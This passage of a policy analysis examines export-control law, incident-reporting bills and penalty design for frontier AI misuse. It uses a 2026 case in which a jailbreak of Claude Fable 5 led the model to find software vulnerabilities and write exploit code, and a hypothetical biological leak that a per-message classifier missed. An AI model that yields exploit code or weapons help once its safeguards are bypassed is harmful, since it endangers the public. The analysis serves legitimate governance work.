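The developer might also argue that running a chatbot is a service and exports nothing. Companies that sell cloud computing have long relied on BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote use of software as outside the rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". That reasoning fails if the chatbot's answer contains the technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier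 AI*, says the definition of technology arguably covers a model's outputs. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts much of the government's case against Anthropic, but accepts that an output is plainly released to the user who receives it.

The developer would most likely be the exporter. Under the EAR, the exporter is the party in the United States that controls the sending, and in the invented case the developer's servers generated the answers and sent them. If an American business had built its own product on the model and passed the answers to a foreign customer, that business would probably be the exporter. The developer's position would be harder to judge if the user had reached the model through a rented American server, as the influenza researcher did, because the answers would have gone first to an American address.

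The developer's ignorance would help it against criminal charges, which require a wilful violation, but BIS can impose civil penalties on a company that didn't know it was breaking the rules. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court upheld this kind of strict liability under an earlier export law. The developer could therefore have been breaking the law for five weeks before anyone on its staff read the conversations. BIS does not appear ever to have penalised a developer for a model's answer, and it would be harsh to start with one that had reported the leak itself.

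A separate rule becomes important from day 44, when the developer knows much more. It forbids Americans from giving any support, including services, that they know will help develop chemical or biological weapons, even if no listed item is involved. If the developer left the three accounts open for the police to watch, this rule could legally require it to block biology requests from those accounts.

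### Weights, answers and access

The government could try to control three different things, and each has a different legal basis.

| Target of the control | What the foreign user receives | Legal basis | Effect in the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | A copy of the model | Strongest, though no entry on the control list now names weights | None, because the weights stayed on the developer's servers |
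| An answer | Text that may contain controlled technology | Arguable, and depends on the text | The developer may have needed a licence |
| Access to the model | The ability to ask it questions | New and disputed | Every foreign user would need permission, whatever they asked |

Rozenshtein notes that a control on the weights would affect a developer's own foreign staff, some of whom might be the researchers best placed to repair the model. The control would not affect ordinary users of a hosted model.

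A control on access is the broadest kind of control and the hardest to justify. BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Users of a hosted model never see its weights or source code. The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But Harvard Law Review points out that engineers can also slowly reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, and the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access, so it seems to have thought that BIS lacked this power. According to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI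 Chips*, the Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November.

For a CBRN leak, controlling the model's answer makes the most sense, because the danger is in what the model told the user. In June 2026 the government instead controlled model access.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards (a jailbreak). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

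Officials tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It said Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any country or to give any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

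Lutnick had sent what export lawyers call an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. The requirement applies immediately, without a public rule. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters concerned particular customers who might be involved in weapons programmes, whereas this one covered nearly everyone who wasn't American.

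Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the letter cited. The first is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a rule that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support for that concern, but it knows of no precedent for using the rule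 against every foreign person regardless of country.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick loosened the order to let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

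Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

### What each side claimed

The government's case was that Anthropic had released a dangerous model, learned of a serious weakness and kept selling it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and that officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the best legal argument for this approach, which is that if a jailbreak could release dangerous abilities to foreigners, a cautious government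 would stop the release first and settle the technical argument afterwards.

Anthropic described the same jailbreak as minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, it complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company warned that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

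Those tests are the most useful public evidence of how much uplift the jailbreak gave. If the results are right, taking Fable 5 offline put almost nothing out of attackers' reach. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a lot of money at stake, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government has not published anything comparable. Officials may have worried less about the flaws listed in Amazon's report than about what the same trick might produce next. That would be a reasonable concern, but they never explained it publicly.

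### How well the order worked as containment

Both models were offline within hours of the order, on a Friday evening. No other power described so far works that quickly. Such speed would matter a great deal after a leak through a short prompt that anyone could copy.

The order was much less precise, because it restricted a category of people when the danger came from a technique. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a Canadian hospital lost its software. The order also cut off Anthropic's foreign employees for two weeks while the company tried to fix the problem. It affected customers indirectly too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to check whether any internal tool called the models automatically and which of their staff were foreign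 nationals.

The order did not explain what the government feared. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions about it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence showed a risk of military intelligence use, whether other models had the same abilities and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. An exporter ought to be able to learn these things from the order itself.

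Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, partly explained the order at a hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and had not gone through the interagency review that licence applications get. Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But Anthropic says that researchers from that office tested both the safeguards it had before the order and those it had afterward, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic is describing the researchers' view accurately, Kessler's explanation is hard to accept without more evidence.

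Opportunities to challenge the order were the weakest part of the process. The 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court, so a company generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. The government withdrew the order a week later, which left a judge little reason to decide the question. The withdrawal letter lets Commerce reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. As Spencer Fane notes, the letter sets no criteria for doing so and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

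In one of those commitments, Anthropic promised to inform the government of malicious activity, and its announcement says it will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns. The export order therefore led to something close to the duty to report leaks that Congress has not passed, but for only one company. The duty's exact terms are secret, it doesn't bind Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic could lose its best models if it breaks it. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. He has a point, since other developers can't tell from the episode what they would have to report.

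The threat of another letter may affect those developers anyway. Under a June executive order, the government's pre-release testing of models is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

An is-informed letter could still be useful after a CBRN leak if officials wrote it more narrowly. A separate EAR provision on chemical and biological weapons lets BIS require a licence for exports to a particular user where the risk of weapons use is unacceptable. BIS could order the developer in the invented case to stop giving biological help to the person behind the three accounts. This order would resemble the letters about Chinese chip buyers and would not affect other users. It would fail if the person came back under another name, and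 it could not cover an American user in the United States.

Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has also proposed a way to decide how urgent a jailbreak is. The scheme would score how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. It is designed for cyberattacks, but the same scores would help after a biological leak. The hypothetical leak would score high on added ability and low on ease of discovery. A regulator that published such scores, with a threshold for each response, would at least have to explain why it ordered a shutdown.

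### Commerce rules since June

The next major Commerce rule on AI, which took effect on 19 November 2026, concerned hardware. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies when a data centre changes how it uses chips it already has.

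The rule doesn't settle whether a model's answer is an export. The hypothetical user rented no chips and used far less computing power than the threshold. WilmerHale reads the rule as a significant exception to the old guidance on cloud services, so BIS has become more willing to regulate remote use. But the rule still ties the restriction to a physical product, which gives it a firmer basis than the letter to Anthropic had.

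The November rule also formally removed the only entry on the control list for model weights. The Biden administration had created the entry in January 2025, and the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that a related rule on weights produced abroad was also removed. Commerce therefore has no published standard for when a model is too dangerous to export, although it has already stopped the export of two models.

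### Reporting one's own violation

If the developer concludes it may have exported controlled technology, it can make a voluntary self-disclosure to BIS's enforcement office. Companies have used this procedure for decades to report their own mistakes, such as sending a machine to the wrong buyer.

For a significant violation, the company first sends a short notice, then has 180 days to investigate and submit a full account of what it exported, how the violation happened and who was involved. For minor violations, it can file a shorter account and cover several violations in one report. BIS gives full credit only if the notice arrives before the government learns of the violation from someone else. In a serious case, disclosure normally limits the starting point for a civil penalty to half the legal maximum. Deliberately hiding a significant violation counts against the company.

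Several features of this procedure would suit a law on leaks. Like the two-stage reports that Arnold and Llerena propose, it separates a quick notice from the full explanation. It gives small mistakes less attention than large ones. It also rewards those who come forward first, which helps the authorities because they rarely know on their own which violation to look for.

The timetable is too slow, though. A developer that gave notice on day 44 could wait until day 224 to explain what its model had disclosed. The notice would also go to export-violation investigators, who may not recognise an urgent biological threat. A developer should call the FBI first and disclose the export violation to BIS the same day. BIS expects the full account to name those involved, but the Stored Communications Act may forbid the developer to name the user.

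A developer will also self-disclose only if it believes it has something to disclose. Because it is unclear whether an answer can be an export, its lawyers could reasonably advise that it has broken no rule. BIS could change this by publishing guidance on when an answer contains controlled technology, with examples that reveal nothing dangerous.

### Sending evidence to foreign investigators

A developer that cooperates with a foreign investigation could break the same rules again. If the European Commission asked for the logs of all three accounts and they contained controlled technology, sending them to Brussels would be an export and might need a licence. US officials have up to 90 days to decide on a licence application or refer it upwards, and meanwhile the developer could face a European fine for withholding information.

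Letting a foreign national read controlled technology in the United States is a deemed export, so inviting the investigators to California doesn't solve the problem. Before anyone opened a weapons-relevant log, an outside team like the one that examined the Hugging Face attack would need to check each member's nationality, and the developer would need to do the same for its own engineers and biologists. The EAR have an exception for friendly governments, but it generally excludes items that BIS controls because of chemical or biological weapons. Possible nuclear weapons information comes under separate, stricter rules.

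The developer can avoid much of the difficulty by sending less. It could report that the model gave substantial help with one stage of a biological project, and that the classifier missed this because it scored each message separately. That report should contain no controlled technology, and a regulator checking whether the safeguard works seldom needs more. A foreign police force trying to work out what a suspect can make may need the text of the conversation. The FBI could obtain the text with a warrant and pass it to the other government. The developer would then also not have to judge whether a foreign agency can be trusted with it.

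A standing permission would be faster for close allies. BIS could create a licence exception that lets developers send leaked content to named agencies abroad that are investigating a severe misuse incident, if the agency stores it securely and the developer tells BIS within a day or two. BIS can usually make rules without public consultation, as it did in November. It could also approve foreign members of a developer's response team before any incident, so that they aren't shut out of the repair as Anthropic's foreign staff were.

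The European Union and the United Kingdom would need matching permissions, because their dual-use rules also cover technology sent electronically. Under the EU's 2021 regulation, making controlled technology available online to someone outside the EU counts as an export. Both systems exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research. Neither generally treats sharing technology with a foreign colleague within the country as an export, so a French developer could let a Canadian engineer in Paris read a leaked answer more easily than an American developer could let one in San Francisco.

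The EU regulation comes closer than the EAR to describing what a chatbot does, because it covers "technical assistance", which includes instruction, advice and passing on working knowledge. A provider that knows its assistance with a listed item is meant for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon must notify its national authority, which decides whether the assistance needs authorisation. This duty applies even if no one has been hurt. But it concerns help the provider is about to give, so a European developer that discovered a leak, closed the accounts and offered no more help might have nothing to notify. The duty also applies only if the provider knows the user's purpose, which the developer in the invented case doesn't.

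## Penalties, legal protection and the incentive not to look

Many of the duties described so far begin only when the developer knows something, so a developer that rarely reviews its logs will rarely have anything to report. Mandatory reporting could therefore give the authorities more of the information companies have, but also discourage companies from looking for misuse. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns of the same problem with safety tests, which some developers may run less rigorously if they must disclose the results.

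### When it pays not to look

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to pay for better monitoring this year. The chance of a serious incident is p, and the monitoring costs m. If the developer looks, it finds any incident, reports it and bears a cost R in lawsuits, lost customers and staff time. If it doesn't look, outsiders discover the incident with probability q, and the developer then bears a larger cost F. A developer that cares only about its own costs will look only if:

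m + pR < pqF

The left side is the expected cost of looking, and the right side is the expected cost of not looking. The figures in this table are illustrative and in millions of dollars. They start from p = 0.2, m = 5, R = 40, q = 0.3 and F = 100.

| Case | Looking | Not looking |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 13 | 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6 |
| F rises to 200 | 13 | 12 |
| R falls to 5 instead | 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6 | 6 |
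| R falls to 5 and F rises to 200 | 6 | 12 |
| As in the row above, but outsiders discover only one incident in 20 | 6 | 0.2 × 0.05 × 200 = 2 |

At the starting figures, the developer saves $7 million by not looking. Cutting the cost of a self-reported incident to $5 million removes that saving, but the developer has a financial reason to look only if the cost of being caught also rises.

The last row is closest to a CBRN leak that has hurt nobody, because outsiders would be unlikely to discover it. F would have to exceed $600 million before monitoring saved the developer money. Legal protection alone couldn't give the developer a financial reason to monitor, because monitoring would cost $5 million even if reporting cost nothing.

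The model assumes that monitoring catches every incident. If it caught only 70%, monitoring would cost 9.3 in the fourth case, still less than 12. The model also leaves out what a developer gains from monitoring, such as the chance to close a gap before someone does worse with it. OpenAI and Anthropic already monitor their models without a general law ordering them to, so the realistic danger is that a developer monitors less thoroughly than it could. It might not extend its classifier to novel toxins, or it might compare linked accounts monthly instead of weekly. A badly designed law would discourage optional effort like the follow-up that led Anthropic to the chikungunya platform.

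### What each penalty would punish

| Rule and status, December 2026 | Maximum penalty | Could it punish a developer for not looking? |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9477, a bill | $2 million a day | Not under its reporting duty |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | $1 million a day for each violation | Yes, if the developer had promised to monitor |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a bill | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | Not through the $20 million penalty |
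| California SB 53, in force | $1 million per violation | Yes, if a large developer had promised to monitor |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Depends on what the developer's safety plan promises |
| EU AI Act, in force | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if weak monitoring breaches the duty to reduce systemic risk |

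H.R. 9477, the incident-reporting bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would strongly discourage a developer from hiding a leak it had found. If reporting the leak would cost the developer $40 million and a hidden leak had a 30% chance of being discovered, hiding it would be cheaper on average unless the penalty exceeded about $133 million. At the bill's maximum rate, the penalty would reach that level after 67 days. If legal protection cut the cost of reporting to $5 million, the penalty would be large enough to make reporting cheaper after nine days. Actual penalties could be much lower, because the Secretary of Commerce would have to consider culpability, past violations and good-faith efforts to comply.

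A developer that never looked for misuse would owe no penalty under this reporting duty, however high the daily rate. The penalty could even discourage looking, because only a developer that has found something can miss the deadline. In the model, the risk of missing the deadline adds to R and leaves F unchanged.

The FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives has a lower daily penalty but covers more kinds of failure. A large developer would have to follow its own published safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it did. The auditor's fee could not depend on the result. If the company promised in its framework to review linked accounts weekly and quietly stopped, each day could be a violation, even if no leak had occurred.

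Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that the Kill Switch bill ordinarily caps fines at $2 million a day, but sets a rate of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Even the higher fine may not be enough on its own to make the biggest companies comply, though defiance would have other consequences. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so if an order shut down all its products, it could lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines for refusing. For the smallest company the bill covers, with $500 million in annual revenue, a day of the same fine would equal about 15 days' revenue.

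California's fixed maximum has the same weakness. For the $20 billion company, $1 million is less than half an hour's revenue. The EU's maximum is a percentage of turnover, so it grows with the company and would reach €600 million on turnover of €20 billion.

### What a protected report leaves exposed

A use restriction lowers R by stopping others from using a company's report against it. H.R. 9477 has a broad one, under which nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case, or demand it during a lawsuit. Governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Submitting the report would not waive attorney-client privilege, which keeps a company's discussions with its lawyers confidential. These protections, like the bill's trade-secret protection, would still apply if another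 agency received the report.

The bill makes three sensible exceptions. Agencies could use the information to prevent or reduce a danger, and the Secretary could use it to enforce the reporting duty. A developer could still be liable for the leak if the evidence came from somewhere other than the report. The restriction protects only the developer, so prosecutors could use the report against the user.

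The third exception may be hard to apply. If the police read the report and then found the same facts in a reseller's records, the developer would argue that the report had led them there. The bill doesn't say which side would have the burden of proof. When the government compels a person to testify under a grant of immunity, *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) requires prosecutors to show that their evidence came from an independent source. Congress should decide on a rule before a serious case forces a court to do so.

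Besides the report, the restriction covers only material that the developer created for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting it. This rightly excludes the conversation logs, which victims may need, but it also excludes an engineer's memo that both explains the failure to the government and proposes a repair. Lawyers would therefore have a reason to control who writes anything down. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* already advises companies facing new cyber reporting rules to assess incidents within a privileged internal investigation. That protects the company but could slow the engineers who need to learn what went wrong. Protecting candid technical analysis while leaving the logs and underlying facts available to courts would reduce the problem.

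A careful developer could also lose protection by contacting the right agencies. H.R. 9477 protects information submitted under its own provisions, and a call to the FBI or a self-disclosure to BIS, the export-control agency, would not clearly qualify. BIS could then argue that it had learned of the export independently. The restriction should cover any prompt notice to a listed agency about the same leak, so that developers can report quickly without losing legal protection.

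The FRONTIER bill's reporting section contains no comparable restriction. State attorneys general who opted in to receive reports could also sue developers that break the section's rules, so the rules could be enforced even if federal officials did nothing. But a developer might disclose less in a report that could go to an office that later sues it. Congress could still let states punish late or false reports but bar them from using an honest report to bring a case over the leak itself.

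### Pilots who report their own mistakes

US aviation has used a similar bargain for 50 years. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System followed in 1976. Pilots and other aviation workers send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration does not use the reports for enforcement, and a pilot who reports a violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was not deliberate. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

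NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports, so people will admit mistakes in large numbers when they trust the recipient. That total doesn't prove that the reports prevented crashes, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period. NASA also warns that voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is.

Immunity would do less for AI developers than for pilots. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude usually finds out without paying for an investigation, whereas a developer may need classifiers, biologists and weeks of work to find a leak. In terms of the model, the aviation system lowers R for people whose m is close to zero. The separation between NASA and the regulator would still be worth copying. H.R. 9477 would have the Secretary of Commerce both receive reports and impose penalties, but a developer might speak more freely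 if a different office received the reports.

### Banks have to look

US banking law more directly addresses the incentive not to look. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department, generally within 30 days of detecting them. The law protects banks from civil lawsuits over these reports and forbids them to tell the customer. They must also run programmes designed to detect money laundering, so a bank can't avoid the reporting duty by ignoring its own records.

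TD Bank tried to save money on its anti-money-laundering programme. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. Prosecutors found that over six years its automated monitoring had not covered 92% of its transactions by value, or about $18 trillion. The case shows that a government can punish a company for failing to look, but also that the failure can last for years, even in an industry with full-time examiners.

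The system produces far too many reports for investigators to read closely. Banks filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day. A bank may face a large fine for missing a criminal but usually faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer, so cautious staff report doubtful cases to protect the bank. The safe harbour may add to this defensive over-reporting by removing one of the few deterrents to filing an unnecessary report.

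A duty to report AI leaks would create the same temptation if Congress combined strong protection with severe penalties for silence. As with user referrals, a narrow duty and a specialist's explanation of each report would reduce that temptation. The government should also tell developers which reports were useful, because without feedback they can't learn which leaks are worth reporting.

### A duty to monitor

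Congress could require developers to do a minimum amount of monitoring. The rules might set the subjects a classifier must cover, how often staff review linked accounts, and how often outsiders test whether the system works. Arnold and Llerena want a similar minimum standard for risk assessments.

In the model, this would help most where outsiders are unlikely to discover a leak. Suppose an audit has a 50% chance of catching a developer that lacks the required monitoring, and the penalty is $20 million. The expected cost of not looking then rises by $10 million. In the last row of the table, that raises it from $2 million to $12 million, while looking would still cost $6 million. The developer would face this expected penalty even if no incident occurred and no outsider saw the logs.

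The FRONTIER bill would partly address this problem. It would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed assessor. The assessor would examine their "risk-monitoring", report on it at least every six months and describe any limits on its own access. The assessments would help most if the government's rules specified what adequate monitoring for CBRN misuse involves. Those rules should leave decisions about naming users to a separate process, to reduce the Fourth Amendment problem with compulsory searches.

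Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason magazine that regulation can create a "false baseline of safety". Companies might meet the minimum and stop competing to do better. This can happen, especially if the rules keep requiring a particular classifier design. But customers can't easily see how well a developer looks for weapons misuse, so they can't reward the best one. The dispute over data retention showed that customers may even prefer a developer that looks less, and a minimum would stop developers from competing by looking less. The FRONTIER bill would also make officials review its framework requirements every year, which gives them a chance to raise the standard.

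### Employees who know that nobody is looking

An employee may know about a leak recorded only in a private log that outsiders can't see, or know that managers cancelled the review that would have found it. Whistleblower protection therefore raises the chance that either is discovered. If it raised q from 0.3 to 0.6 at the model's starting figures, the expected penalty for not looking would rise from 6 to 12.

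California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The reviewer in the invented case could probably use this protection if managers decided to tell nobody, even though the developer might have no duty to report. But the law doesn't protect some people who might notice a leak, such as an outside contractor who reads flagged conversations.

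H.R. 9477 doesn't protect employees. Congress should add protection for staff and contractors who report a CBRN leak or report that a developer has abandoned required monitoring. It should name an office they can contact and let them describe the failure without handing over the conversations. Otherwise, an employee might have to choose between staying silent and illegally copying material that shouldn't be copied.

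### The cyber reporting law that has yet to start

The federal government relied for years on companies to report cyberattacks voluntarily, and Congress has already decided that this was not enough. After the SolarWinds intrusion and the attack on Colonial Pipeline, it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Covered companies will have to report substantial incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing they have occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours.

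More than four years later, these duties are still not in force. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed its September 2026 target for finishing it. It sent the final version to the White House on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. CIRCIA therefore provides no evidence yet about whether compulsion produces better reports.

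The CIRCIA rulemaking does provide evidence about delay. Companies complained about the proposed rule's scope, its cost and its overlap with other reporting duties. CISA estimated that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). A law on frontier AI would cover far fewer, so officials should be able to finish its rules sooner. But H.R. 9477 would give the Secretary 180 days to decide which models and developers it covers, and nobody would have to report until that decision was made. If it took as long as the CIRCIA rule has, a law passed in early 2027 might not bind anyone until about 2032. Congress could avoid this by defining an initial group of developers in the statute, based on training compute or revenue, and letting the Secretary adjust it later.

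CIRCIA also limits duplicate reports by letting a company skip its report to CISA if it reports to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. The developer in the invented case might owe notices to several federal and state offices, and a similar arrangement would let its staff write one account and return to the investigation.

### What experts expected to work

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey on 27 safety measures. The survey was sent to 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, CBRN risks or discrimination, and 76 completed it. They used a five-point scale to rate whether each measure would effectively reduce each of four kinds of risk.

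Incident reporting, which the survey combined with sharing security information, had the most support. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% of respondents agreed that it would be effective, compared with 62% to 87% for independent audits before release and 66% to 75% for whistleblower protection. Several respondents wanted reports to include near misses, and some thought clear incentives to report were crucial. One warned that too many reports could overwhelm the people reading them.

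These numbers support reporting in principle, but not any particular law. Only about 12 respondents specialised in CBRN risks and six worked in industry. People who already worried about AI may also have been more willing to finish a long questionnaire. More importantly, respondents had to assume that every measure was legally required, well run and overseen by a competent regulator. The survey therefore couldn't compare compulsory with voluntary reporting, and it excluded the problem of a developer that prefers not to look for misuse. Uuk and colleagues also caution that respondents who thought a measure would work did not necessarily want governments to adopt it.

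### The case for staying voluntary

Voluntary cooperation can begin quickly, as OpenAI's did after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic published its biological cases although no law clearly required it to. A legal duty might make both companies more cautious, with lawyers deciding how little they could disclose.

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, suggest ways to strengthen a voluntary system. Developers would receive safety information from others only if they contributed their own. They could also pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. Reports to competitors could omit the developer's name, while trusted government agencies would still receive it. A voluntary system could start before Congress agreed on legislation, and would be especially useful for warning other companies about a new way around their filters.

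But voluntary cooperation is fast only when the company wants to cooperate, as OpenAI's late notice to Australia showed. A deposit would not help with a company that refused to join. Kolt and colleagues themselves expect developers to hesitate unless they know their competitors will face the same risks. A law can give them that assurance more reliably than a voluntary agreement, which lasts only until one important member leaves.

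The risk of losing trust is a better reason for caution. An engineer may tell a friendly official about a half-understood failure over the phone but refuse to put it in a formal report. A law can preserve some of this trust by punishing only deliberate lies or long silences, not early mistakes. It can also allow voluntary reports of events below the legal threshold. CISA still encourages voluntary reports of cyber incidents while its compulsory rule is pending. In November, it added standard descriptions of attackers' methods to its form so that staff could connect related incidents. Developers could use a similar form to report blocked weapons requests, whether or not the law required it.

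The burden on small companies depends on how Congress defines a developer. Critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* objected in June 2026 to an "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing requirements. The FRONTIER bill would apply its reporting duty only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which few small companies can afford. H.R. 9477 could also cover a start-up that substantially modifies someone else's powerful model, and a fine of $2 million a day could put such a company out of business within a week.

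Exempting every small company would leave a gap, because a ten-person start-up's modified model could give a user as much weapons help as a large developer's. The start-up should have to make the same urgent phone call as a large developer, but it shouldn't have to employ its own biologists or pay for an audit every six months. The government could lend it a specialist to read the logs, and could set a lower maximum fine for honest mistakes.
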